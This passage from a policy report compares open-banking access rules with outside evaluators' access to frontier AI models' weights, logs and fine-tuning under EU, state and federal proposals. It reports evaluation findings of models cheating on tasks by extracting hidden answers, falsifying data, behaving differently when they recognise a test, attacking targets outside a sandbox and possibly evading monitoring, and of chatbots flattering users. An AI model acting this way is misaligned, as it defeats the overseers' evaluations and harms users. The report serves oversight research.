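The platform can object to the terms of access, but it cannot choose a researcher who is more sympathetic to it. Trade secrets justify looking for another means of access, but they do not automatically justify refusal.

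In July 2025 the Commission adopted a delegated act that supplied the missing detail, and the second route opened on 29 October 2025. The act gives coordinators 80 working days to decide on an application. It also requires platforms to publish an overview of the data they hold, so that researchers know what to request. For sensitive data, the coordinator can require the researcher to work in a secure environment.

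Enforcement so far has concerned access to public data, the easier route. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches, one of which was obstructing researchers. X's terms forbade eligible researchers from collecting public data independently, for example by scraping, and its access process put up unnecessary barriers. In October 2025 the Commission had preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok used burdensome procedures that often left researchers with partial or unreliable data.

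These resemble the obstacles that banks created. The first fine came more than two years after the duty began to apply to the first large platforms in August 2023, even though the data were already public. The route to private data is too new for these cases to show how well it works.

The DSA can cover an AI developer if its product works as a search engine. In 2025 OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search feature, well above the threshold. A researcher might be able to use Article 40 to request records of how such a service answered questions about an election, but it would be much harder to argue that a right to "data" includes fine-tuning the model.

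### California, New York and Illinois

US states have mostly required disclosure. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks, which are their own rules for managing severe risks.

California set the pattern with SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Center Forward (2026). Large developers must publish a framework that covers their use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a model, they must also disclose to what extent outside evaluators were involved. The law gives no outsider a right to test the model, so a developer that used no outside evaluators could presumably comply by saying so.

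*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, defends this approach as a way to gather evidence before legislators commit to stricter rules. Under this approach, companies design their own safety practices and public bodies check their claims. The report also finds that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and must still decide which companies to cover and how detailed their frameworks should be. Without a right to inspect the model, the state has to verify a developer's claims largely from information the developer supplies.

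Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act as enacted. The act closely follows California's law and takes effect in January 2027. Slashdot's *New York Launches Nation's First State AI Testing Program* (2026) reports that the state is also setting up a research centre at Binghamton University to test AI systems independently. The centre will probably need the developer's consent to test an unreleased model or one without safeguards.

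Illinois went further with SB 315, which requires a third-party audit. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists it as one of three frontier AI laws enacted by states. *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the audit is annual and mainly checks whether a developer follows its own guidelines and makes the disclosures the law requires. A developer with weak guidelines could therefore pass, and the auditor could do much of the work without access to a model.

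The bill also raised the question of who should qualify for access, which PSD2 answered with licensing. John Curran, the Republican leader in the Illinois Senate, complained that he saw nothing to stop his next-door neighbour from becoming an auditor. Capitol Wolf's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* also reports that later amendments removed some Republicans' concerns about the audits.

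### Massachusetts would require testing every 120 days

The Massachusetts Senate approved a stronger rule on 24 July 2026 as part of an economic development bill (Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026)). Like Illinois, the state would require an annual compliance audit. The Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3228* would also require a developer to hire at least one third party to evaluate its frontier models for each type of catastrophic risk at least once every 120 days.

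The evaluator would form its own view of the danger instead of only checking the developer's promises. It would also review the developer's latest risk report, noting any claims it disagreed with and judging whether the redactions were appropriate. It would publish its own report, which the developer could redact only for reasons such as trade secrets, security and public safety. METR has done much of this voluntarily in its reviews of Anthropic.

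The evaluator would have access to all "reasonably necessary" materials, including the developer's most capable frontier models, and could ask questions that the developer must reasonably answer. The text does not limit access to released models, so it would cover the hands-on testing that METR's October assessment of Anthropic lacked. But it does not define access to a model, so a developer might offer an ordinary query interface and argue that the evaluator did not need more.

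If the evaluator disagreed, the penalties would be little help. Section 5 penalises a developer for failing to publish or transmit a required document, making a false statement, failing to report an incident, or breaking its own framework, but not for refusing access. The attorney general might argue that a report based on inadequate access is not a compliant document, but this is an uncertain basis for a case. The evaluator's best protection would be to say publicly what it had been unable to see, since its report must describe the information it reviewed.

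The provision is stricter about independence. An evaluator could not depend financially on the developer and would have to tell the attorney general who funded the work. The developer could pay market rates unless the state arranged other funding, but could not tie payment to the result. The attorney general would also set standards for evaluators and explore licensing them.

The timetable is less well designed, because evaluations could begin before anyone has settled who is qualified to do them. *Senate No. 3224* (2026), the Massachusetts Senate amendment that added these duties, would start evaluations on 1 January 2027 or 180 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The attorney general would have a year from the act's effective date to prepare the plan for evaluator standards.

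The provision has split the AI companies. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic is at odds with other large technology firms. Anthropic called the proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* names two AI safety groups, Encode and Secure AI Project, as supporters.

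OpenAI prefers Illinois's annual audit. Its head of state policy, Donnie Fowler, told Ryan that the Illinois rule resembles a yearly car inspection, while the Massachusetts one would take the engine apart every few months. OpenAI also warns that the reviews would slow the release of models that could improve cybersecurity. The Massachusetts text does not require companies to wait for an evaluation before releasing a model, so any delay would have to come from the demands on staff or a company's own caution. Fowler's concern about inconsistent state rules is stronger, because each new state could add its own tests and deadlines.

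In comments on an earlier Massachusetts bill, the technology trade associations CCIA and SIIA (2026) objected to a simpler audit duty too, citing practical problems with implementing it.

Mendelsohn (2026) reports in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* that the House passed its version of the economic development bill without any frontier AI rules. Six legislators began negotiating a common text on 30 July and were still negotiating in early December. For the bill to become law, both chambers must pass the same text by 5 January 2027, when the session ends, and Governor Maura Healey must agree to it. If they miss the deadline, the bill does not carry over to the next session.

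### The FRONTIER Act would license outside assessors

The most detailed text is the federal FRONTIER Act, or H.R. 9925, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) creates two layers of outside review:

| | Compliance audit, Section 4(c) | Independent verification, Section 5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Which developers** | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
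| **Who does the review** | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | An independent verification organisation (IVO) with a federal licence |
| **Question** | Does the developer follow its own framework? | Do the framework and safeguards reduce catastrophic risk enough? |
| **Frequency** | Every year | At least every six months |

Both revenue and spending must exceed the thresholds. A company that spent $20 billion on a powerful model but kept it private and sold nothing would therefore be exempt from both reviews, though it would still have to report serious incidents.

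The access clauses are broad. Section 4(c) gives auditors timely access to the materials, records, personnel, systems and other information "reasonably necessary" for their work, and Section 5(e) does the same for IVOs. Logs would clearly count as records. The right to question personnel could matter as much as access to logs, since METR and Redwood relied on interviews with OpenAI staff to learn how monitoring worked.

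Developers could impose security protocols. For auditors, these might include a ban on taking notes or copying files, or a requirement to read everything on the developer's premises. Such rules may prevent leaks, but they could also make a large set of logs almost useless, because an evaluator cannot read a million transcripts by hand and may not want to rely on the developer's own model to summarise them. The clause for IVOs is better because it requires the protocols to be reasonable and "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information.

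An IVO's report would also have to describe any material limit on the IVO's scope, access or information. The IVO would send the report to the developer and the government at the same time, so the developer could not suppress it. The developer would then publish a redacted version, and officials could challenge redactions they thought too broad. This would improve considerably on the terms of METR's misalignment review, which Anthropic could have vetoed.

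A developer that refused to give an IVO access would face a penalty of up to $1 million for each day of the violation. A month's refusal could cost about $30 million, and a year's about $365 million. The annual figure is serious even for a large company, but a developer might accept the cost of a short delay around an important release. The penalty also depends on someone bringing a case. An IVO can refer a violation to the federal or state attorneys general, but it may hesitate to report the developer that pays it.

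Licensing partly corrects this incentive. The government must revoke an IVO's licence if a model the IVO has verified turns out to be inadequately safe, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. An IVO that accepts poor access therefore risks its business. However, IVOs might protect themselves by issuing long lists of recommendations.

If an IVO finds that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can temporarily suspend the model's development or use. Massachusetts, by contrast, would only publish the findings.

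### Would an IVO be able to fine-tune the model?

Suppose an IVO asks to fine-tune a model that refuses to answer questions about biological weapons. The developer instead offers a version with weaker refusals, together with the records of its own fine-tuning tests.

The bill does not clearly settle this. The IVO could argue that it cannot judge the safeguards without trying to remove them. The developer could reply that the IVO's task is to assess its framework and risk management, and that records are enough for that. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary*, from Lori Trahan's office, mentions access to materials, records and assessments but not hands-on use of the model. An attorney general might have to sue to settle the question, and by then the developer could have replaced the model.

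PSD2's wording was also general, but the EU's technical rules and the EBA's Opinion later made it more precise. The FRONTIER Act directs a new Under Secretary of Commerce to set minimum requirements for assessments, which might similarly clarify what the law requires for fine-tuning. But the Act does not require a technical standard for access. It also does not specify response times, query limits, how long an old model must stay available, or whether outsiders must get tools as good as those the developer's own staff have. A developer could provide every file an IVO requested, but slowly and in an awkward format, and dispute whether it had broken the law.

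The bill gives independent researchers no right of access. They could send the government a report of a critical safety incident, which officials "may" review, and they could read the redacted reports of auditors and IVOs. The bill does not protect researchers if a developer closes their accounts for testing its safeguards.

Even good access would not guarantee a good assessment. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is still very difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. If a law required fine-tuning and the evaluator did it badly, the result could still be misleading.

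### Supporters, critics and the calendar

Trahan calls the FRONTIER Act the strongest frontier AI safety legislation ever introduced. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had criticised an earlier draft, now supports the bill, according to a statement from Trahan's office published by Capitol Releases. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations and overrides state safeguards.

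Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. The sponsors' summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets, and the section would presumably block the Massachusetts evaluations too. In June, OpenAI proposed a similar arrangement, which the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) describes as writing the state laws into federal law and then preventing states from adding more. For evaluators, the FRONTIER Act would offer better enforcement than Massachusetts, but it would remove the state's explicit right to use the most capable models.

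The bill would also give one official, the Under Secretary, a great deal of power. Developers would not have to hire an IVO until a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one with the capacity to do the work. An Under Secretary who opposed the scheme could delay it by licensing nobody, although a court might eventually intervene. A similar weakness stalled the US open banking rule. Writing access into the statute would protect the right to it from a new administration, but that administration could still withhold the licences outsiders need to use it.

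LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no action by September beyond the bill's referral to two House committees on 23 July. Its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it does not become law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Senator Mark Warner introduced a separate bill in July to create a framework for testing frontier models before deployment, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

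Anthropic has been circulating its own draft AI safety bill, which Politico published on 16 October. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety advocates considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only if it proved in court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Dropping the licence requirement would let more evaluators start work sooner, but might leave developers to vet them. The draft would also override some state laws, although Anthropic said this wording was too imprecise and would change. As of early December, the draft had not been introduced in Congress.

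### Why 10²⁶ operations may be the wrong threshold

The FRONTIER Act applies only to developers that have trained, or started to train, a "frontier model", which it defines as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. California and Massachusetts use the same figure. The total includes later fine-tuning and other training.

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. If the FRONTIER Act had been in force, many of the models outsiders most wanted to examine might not have counted as frontier models.

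Suppose a developer trains one model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, then uses better methods to train a more capable one with 8 × 10²⁵. The first model brings the company under the law. But the framework and the transparency reports need only cover that model, and the IVO's work centres on the framework, so the second model could escape much of the scrutiny. Massachusetts would have the same problem, because its right to test the "most capable frontier models" would cover only the first. If the company had never trained the larger model, neither bill would apply to the company, however much it spent.

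Computing power still has advantages as a threshold. A developer can estimate it before training starts but can only measure capabilities later. A number also leaves less room for argument than a test of "dangerous" capability. But outsiders cannot easily check the number. Kaplan added that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high, so a regulator relying on them might think the law covered a model when it did not.

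The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the US figure. That would cover the second model in this example. The EU also has more flexibility, because the Commission can designate models below the threshold and change the threshold itself. Massachusetts would have its attorney general recommend changes every year, but only the legislature could make them.

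The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary raise the threshold but not lower it. It also requires the Under Secretary to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are a reason to lower it. If efficiency improved fivefold a year, for example, developers could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations using 2 × 10²⁵ after one year and 4 × 10²⁴ after two. The second figure is below even the EU's presumption threshold, and only Congress could lower the US threshold.

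## Where does the comparison with banking fail?

The comparison is weakest for model weights and other internals. A bank customer has a claim to her own records, but nobody outside the developer has a similar claim to a model's weights. An evaluator also cannot check what it receives as easily as an app can check a balance. The comparison works much better for users' conversations, which people can already download and give to researchers. It also holds for compliance, because a developer can make legally required access slow or partial, much as banks did.

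### Nobody outside the developer has a claim to the weights

In open banking, a customer's consent justifies giving a firm access to her bank records. The records describe her money, so the bank has little ground for withholding them from a firm she has chosen. Consent also determines which firms get access, because an app that no customer wants receives no data.

No user can authorise an outsider to examine a model's weights, so a law that opens them needs a justification other than user consent, such as public safety. Governments inspect food factories for the same reason, without asking the owner or the shoppers. Under such a law, someone has to decide on the public's behalf which outsiders get access and what they may look for.

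The risks fall on different people too. A budgeting app that leaks its data mostly harms customers who chose to use it, whereas an evaluator that leaked the weights of a dangerous model could harm people who had never heard of the evaluator. The lesson from banking that consent can settle who gets access therefore doesn't apply to weights or any other part of a model's internals.

### Users can share their own conversations

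Logs of ordinary use are the nearest match to a bank statement. Article 15(3) of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, lets people obtain a copy of the data a company holds about them. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) analyses the ChatGPT histories of 80 people who used this right and donated their copies. The files contained their messages, ChatGPT's replies, timestamps, the model used and any ratings they had given.

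OpenAI's export tool also works outside the EU. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) used it to collect 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. A program on each participant's computer removed names and contact details before the upload. Until then, most of what outsiders knew about use on this scale came from summaries by OpenAI and Anthropic, which nobody else could re-analyse. With the conversations themselves, the researchers could break down OpenAI's broad categories, and they found, for example, religious questions in Nigeria and Pakistan. Personal use made up 55–64% of conversations in each country.

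*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines a much smaller collection of 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, meaning flattery or excessive agreement. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged those thoughts in a third of cases. The study can't show how common such harm is, because it selected people who had suffered it. But the logs let the researchers follow conversations over thousands of messages, which a short test can't do.

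Most people do not donate their chat histories, and those who do differ from other users. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), 767 of 2,884 eligible people completed the study and shared their ChatGPT history. Of those, 425 took part in a follow-up, about 15% of everyone eligible. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found that people who donated their Character.AI chats were more likely to be single and to confide in the chatbot, and tended to have lower well-being. A study of loneliness that ignored this would probably overstate how lonely users are. A budgeting app doesn't have this problem, because it needs only its own customer's data.

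Withdrawing consent is also harder. The 2024 US banking rule limited what an app could keep after a customer withdrew consent. The consent form in *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) warned that researchers could not delete a donor's history later, because they kept no link between the person and the data. Removing that link protects donors' privacy, but it also means researchers cannot tell which file belongs to a donor who wants to withdraw.

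Today's method of donating usage data closely resembles the transaction files that British banks offered in 2015, which very few customers used. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Grounding AI Policy* (2024) recommended that AI companies build tools for donating this data. CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, has also urged companies to do this voluntarily. An interface modelled on open banking could let users choose which conversations to share, with whom and for how long.

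The banking lesson applies almost fully to logs that users can donate, but these are only some of the logs that matter. They don't include records of a developer's own tests or of AI agents working inside the company. METR and Redwood needed such records to investigate the attack on Hugging Face.

### Developers fear bad findings and leaks

A bank that opens its data may lose customers to a competitor. An evaluator doesn't compete with the developer but may find a fault that delays a release or damages the developer's reputation. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators who work for several developers could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

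A bank has reason to sabotage access when the profit it protects exceeds the revenue it loses. Similarly, an AI developer has reason to sabotage an evaluation when it expects to lose more from a bad finding than it would gain from the evaluation, for example in public trust or early warning of a fault.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that an evaluator who fine-tunes its model will find a fault, which would delay a release and cost the developer $500 million. Refusing access avoids an expected cost of $50 million. Under the FRONTIER Act, refusing for 20 days could bring a penalty of up to $20 million. Even if the developer were certain to pay the full penalty, refusing would be worthwhile unless it valued the evaluation at more than $30 million.

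Now suppose the developer's own tests have already shown signs of the fault, so the developer puts the chance at 80%. Blocking the external evaluation now avoids an expected cost of $400 million. The incentive to obstruct is therefore strongest when the evaluation is most needed. A bank's incentive to obstruct a budgeting app doesn't depend on a hidden fault. However, a fault that surfaces after release may cost the developer far more than a delay, and a careful developer will want to know about it.

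A developer's refusal to give an evaluator access can be informative, but fear of leaks is a legitimate reason to refuse. A regulator could ask whether the developer would let the evaluator do the same work in the developer's offices, on its equipment. This would remove much of the risk of a leak while leaving a bad finding just as likely. A developer that still refused might lack the staff to supervise the work, but fear of leaks would be a weaker explanation.

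The EU's fallback to the customer website would work poorly for AI research. A researcher whose special access fails can fall back only on an ordinary account, which doesn't provide activations, fine-tuning or other users' logs. A mandate for AI would therefore have to rely more on penalties and publicity.

### Research questions are open-ended

A budgeting app needs the same fields from every bank each day, but an evaluator's needs may change halfway through a project. If the model gives an odd answer, the evaluator might ask for an earlier version of the model, then for the training data that could explain the change.

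Some requests do recur. For its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final version of the model, a version without guardrails, the raw chain of thought, a setup guide written for outside assessors, and answers to a questionnaire. Developers could agree on standard formats for all of these, and on a label that identifies each model version.

A standard cannot settle what the results mean, so two evaluators with identical access could publish very different figures. METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs to complete software tasks that the model completes half the time. But the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. Counting those attempts as failures gave a time horizon of about 11 hours, while counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving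 them out gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these numbers reliable.

Unlike Australia's closed list of banking data, a standard for AI could cover the common operations and also let researchers submit unusual requests, which developers would have to answer by a deadline. With a closed list, developers would soon have an excuse to refuse anything new.

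### There is no customer screen to compare with

If a budgeting app shows a balance of £412 and the bank's own app shows £420, the customer can see that something is wrong. An evaluator of an AI model has no such reference to check its results against, and may not even know whether the model it tested is the one the public will use.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model in September, Apollo Research tested a "near-final, representative version". Apollo had three days and could see the chain of thought on two of them. An evaluator with only API access can do little to confirm that a version is representative. It could repeat the tests after release, but the public version has filters and hidden reasoning, so a different result could have several causes.

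A harder problem is that the model may behave differently because it recognises a test. In one of Apollo's simulated research tasks, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But across Apollo's tests, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 41% of samples at its second-highest reasoning setting and 51% at the highest. Given this and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

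A model that stopped mentioning tests might still recognize them. Forkast, a technology news site, reports that in Apollo's tests, stated awareness of being tested fell from 43% in a version of GPT-5.5 to 16% in GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo cautioned that the newer model might be less aware, or its awareness might be harder to see.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. The UK's AISI put Astra in simulated hacking tests where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the test in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Astra often considered that the setting might be fake, and sometimes correctly spotted flaws in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that nothing was real, the result would be much weaker evidence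 about how it would treat real systems. But AISI noted that models from other developers had wrongly called parts of their surroundings simulated before real security incidents.

Realistic records seem to make models less likely to suspect a test. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its staff's use of its coding agent, Codex, and had Astra produce the next step in each. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of these cases, far less often than in Apollo's tests, although the tasks and methods differed. The rate in the original traffic was 0.76%, so the simulation was still not fully convincing. The Center for Humane Technology, a US non-profit, points out that logs of real use avoid the problem because there is no test to recognise. However, such logs cannot cover a model that nobody has used yet.

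The EU's parity rule therefore needs a new reference point when applied to AI. Customers see so little of a frontier model that matching their access would not help an evaluator much. Matching the access of the developer's own staff would be better, and would have given Apollo more than three days if OpenAI's own testers had more. But if a model recognises tests, both groups may be misled even when they have the same access.

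### Dozens of projects or billions of requests

JPMorgan has received 1.89 billion data requests in a month. The EU had approved 529 third-party providers by the end of 2021, according to a count cited by Rigby and Sharma (2024) in *Open Banking*. At that scale, a common interface saves a lot of repeated work.

Suppose instead that 20 evaluators each work with five AI developers. They would need 100 connections if each developer had its own interface, but only 20 if the developers shared one. If each connection took an engineer two weeks, the 80 fewer connections would save 160 weeks, or about three years of one engineer's work. This would not justify a body like the UK's, which cost more than £150 million. Much of an evaluator's effort also goes into designing tests and interpreting results, and a common interface would not reduce that work.

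The calculation changes if the law also covers independent researchers. With 300 research groups, a common interface would save 1,200 connections. The case for a common interface is strongest for donated conversations, where millions of users might share similar files with hundreds of groups.

Enforcement is also harder when there are few evaluations. A regulator can calculate a meaningful failure rate from a million bank requests, but not from four evaluations a year. It would have to examine individual complaints, and an evaluator that depends on five developers for all its work may be reluctant to complain.

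### Large intermediaries may gain most

Rigby and Sharma argue that access mandates can strengthen the dominant firms they are meant to weaken, unless governments also break up concentrated markets. Large banks can influence the standards, use the newly available data themselves and buy promising competitors. JPMorgan has bought or invested in more than 40 fintech companies since 2021. The argument is plausible, but it remains a prediction about the US because the US rule never took effect.

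A few data aggregators handle nearly all requests to JPMorgan's systems, but they reached that position through screen scraping and private deals, without an enforceable mandate. Their share shows that access tends to concentrate in a few firms, but is not evidence that open banking laws caused the concentration. A common standard might even have weakened the aggregators by letting small apps connect to banks directly.

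Researcher access to AI models is already concentrated in the same way. METR has assessed risks at four leading developers, while most independent researchers still use customer accounts. A secure office costs a team of three nearly as much as a team of 30, so a mandate with expensive licensing and security requirements would favour organisations that already meet them.

The risk with a dominant aggregator is higher prices, whereas a dominant evaluator can miss the same fault in every developer's models. Giving deep access to a few skilled evaluators may still be safer than giving it to many weak ones, and a large evaluator could host smaller research groups in its secure facilities, much as aggregators serve small apps. The lesson from banking still applies if the law gives new evaluators a realistic way to enter the field.

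### Inspection and audit as rival models

The best argument against the analogy is that outside researchers are less like the apps that receive a bank's data through an interface than like the auditors and government examiners who inspect its books. Apps receive information specified in advance, whereas examiners often look for something the bank would prefer to hide.

| | Open banking | Financial audit | Government inspection |
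|---|---|---|---|
| **Who chooses the questions** | The app and its customer | The auditor, within accounting standards | The inspector, within the law |
| **Why the firm opens up** | The customer consents | The law or investors require an audit | The state can compel it |
| **Who usually pays the outsider** | The customer or the app's other income | The audited firm | Taxpayers or a levy on the industry |
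| **What the public learns** | Nothing directly | A short opinion on the accounts | Often only the penalties |

Inspection suits most of the differences from banking described so far. An inspector needs no user's consent, can take a strange log entry to the engineer who understands it, and can be legally required to keep trade secrets. A common interface is also less necessary when there are only a few inspectors. METR's experience with GPT-5.6 Sol also supports inspection. METR worried that future models might learn to evade monitoring instead of behaving better. It thought an ordinary evaluation before release could not rule this out, because doing so "requires deep access to internal systems". OpenAI also had a legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on private information. METR changed none of its conclusions, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

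Financial audit is a weaker model. Auditors can rely on accounting standards developed over many decades, while evaluators of frontier models still disagree about how to count cheating. Audits can also achieve little if their scope is narrow. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* cites a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. CDT also lists other designs, including government approval before release and assessors embedded inside companies.

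Even with a power to inspect, outsiders may not get useful access. A developer could give an inspector millions of transcripts with no way to search them, or take a month to supply a model that its staff can open in a minute. European regulators had legal powers over banks, yet obstacles to access persisted for years. An inspector of AI companies would need what open banking regulators learned to ask for, including deadlines, usable formats, notice of changes and a measure of whether the access works. For weights and internal logs, inspection is the better model for deciding who gets access and why, but open banking offers more lessons on keeping that access usable.

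Inspectors also investigate the questions the government chooses, and a government can lose interest, as the CFPB did in its own rule. Moore and colleagues could study delusional conversations because 19 people were willing to share their logs, without an agency having to decide that the topic was worth studying or a developer having to agree.

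## Can weights, logs and fine-tuning be opened securely?

Developers can probably give researchers access to all three without losing control of the weights, but some methods are much better tested than others. METR and Redwood have read raw agent logs at OpenAI's offices, and OpenAI's customers have fine-tuned its models without receiving the weights. Secure enclaves, which can hide a model's weights from the evaluator and the evaluator's questions from the developer, have worked in published pilots only on small models.

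Developers' best objection is that a mistake with weights is permanent. A bank can cut off a budgeting app that leaks a customer's transactions, but a developer cannot recall a copy of a model's weights or stop whoever has it from removing the safeguards. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers its LLaMA model, and the weights soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. LLaMA was weak by current standards, and Meta published its successor's weights a few months later. A leak of a model that could help people break into computer systems would be far more serious.

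This is a good reason not to send copies of the weights to dozens of evaluators, but a weaker reason to refuse access to logs, activations or fine-tuning, because a developer can offer those while keeping the weights on its own servers.

### The RUSI taskforce's map of the risks

The framework that Hurel and colleagues published in May 2026 is an attempt to match safeguards to each kind of access. It came from a taskforce at RUSI, the British defence think tank, and covers seven risks:

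- **Model theft:** someone copies the model, or trains an imitation on its outputs.
- **Capability reconstruction:** someone learns enough about the training process to build a similar model.
- **Model manipulation:** someone alters the model, for example by adding a hidden behaviour.
- **Safety bypass:** someone gets around the safeguards and uses abilities the developer meant to block.
- **Accidental exposure:** someone reveals sensitive information by mistake.
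- **Credential compromise:** an attacker steals an evaluator's login.
- **Access persistence:** an account stays open after the evaluation ends, and an attacker exploits it.

Hurel and colleagues treat weaponisation, such as using the model in a cyberattack, as a possible outcome of these risks, but rate it alongside them. A "high" rating means that the attack would be much harder without that type of access. "Medium" means that the access helps an attacker noticeably, and "low" that it helps only indirectly. The report's summary counts six types of access, while the full matrix has eight rows:

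| Type of access | Risks rated high |
|---|---|
| **Queries and outputs** | Safety bypass |
| **Reading internals, including weights** | Model theft, accidental exposure |
| **Changing internals, including fine-tuning** | Model manipulation, safety bypass, weaponisation, access persistence |
| **Settings, such as standing instructions** | None |
| **Training data** | Capability reconstruction, accidental exposure |
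| **Evaluation data and results** | Accidental exposure |
| **Connected tools and systems** | Access persistence |
| **Computing infrastructure** | Credential compromise, access persistence |

Every type of access carries some risk. Changing a model's internals is the riskiest, while ordinary queries and evaluation results are the least risky overall. Stolen logins and forgotten accounts make the other risks worse, so developers need to manage accounts carefully whatever the evaluation involves. Training data could help a competitor rebuild the model, and evaluation results could show an attacker where its safeguards are weak.

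The ratings are expert judgements based on published research, three online workshops held between October and December 2025, and consultations. Overall, 39 experts took part. Google supported the project and staff from frontier AI companies attended the workshops, so the developers' concerns were well represented. Even so, Hurel and colleagues concluded that the risks should be managed with protections suited to each evaluation rather than a blanket restriction.

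The ratings measure how much a type of access would help an attacker, not how often such attacks happen. Of the report's example incidents, only the LLaMA leak involved outside researchers with special access. The matrix also puts activations and weights in the same row, although reading a few activations does not let someone copy the model and run it. It has no row for users' conversations, where the main danger is to users' privacy.

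### Logs: redact what leaves, not what the evaluator reads

METR and Redwood's investigation at OpenAI shows how a developer can share sensitive logs, and how the selection can go wrong. The investigators' full report, which METR published on 26 August 2026, sets out the terms. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts that it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators raised concerns about how complete the data were, OpenAI added an overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts, using a simple search for agents that had used the unsanctioned message board.

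The investigators also had a copy of the board, so they could check the larger set instead of having to trust OpenAI's selection. They picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their set produced well over 95% of the board's activity.

OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts, which included the agents' raw reasoning, but it restricted what the investigators could publish. Their private report quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. This protects trade secrets from the public without hiding evidence from the evaluator, but readers have to trust the paraphrases.

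If there are too many logs to search, the evaluator can take a random sample. An evaluator who reads 3,000 randomly chosen conversations and finds no dangerous answers can be about 95% confident that fewer than one conversation in 1,000 contains one (3 ÷ 3,000 = 0.001). But a service with ten million conversations a day could still produce up to 10,000 dangerous ones. Sampling therefore works well for measuring common problems but can't reliably rule out rare ones. The evaluator should also control the random selection, since a developer that picks the sample could leave out the worst cases.

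Ordinary users' conversations are harder to share than the logs of test agents, because the users have not agreed to let a researcher read them. Removing names is not enough, because a person who mentions her job, her town and a rare illness may still be easy to identify.

A secure reading room reduces this risk. The researcher analyses the records on a computer that the developer or a trusted third party controls, and cannot download them. Staff check the results before releasing them, and might remove any count based on fewer than ten people. The UK's Office for National Statistics uses a similar system to give accredited researchers access to confidential data about people and businesses. As described earlier, EU regulators can already require a secure reading room for sensitive platform data.

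A reading room could let a researcher estimate how often users seek dangerous help and whether the safeguards work, without publishing anyone's conversation. The researcher might still recognise someone they know, so vetting and penalties for misuse are still necessary. The room also needs staff who can check results quickly, or the checks will become another source of delay. OpenAI's arrangement with METR and Redwood was close to a reading room for a frontier model's logs, but it did not test the privacy problem because the logs recorded agents taking a benchmark rather than conversations with customers.

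### Internals: send the code to the model

A research interface could open a model's internals to evaluators by returning the activations for prompts they choose, or by running their code next to the model and returning only the results.

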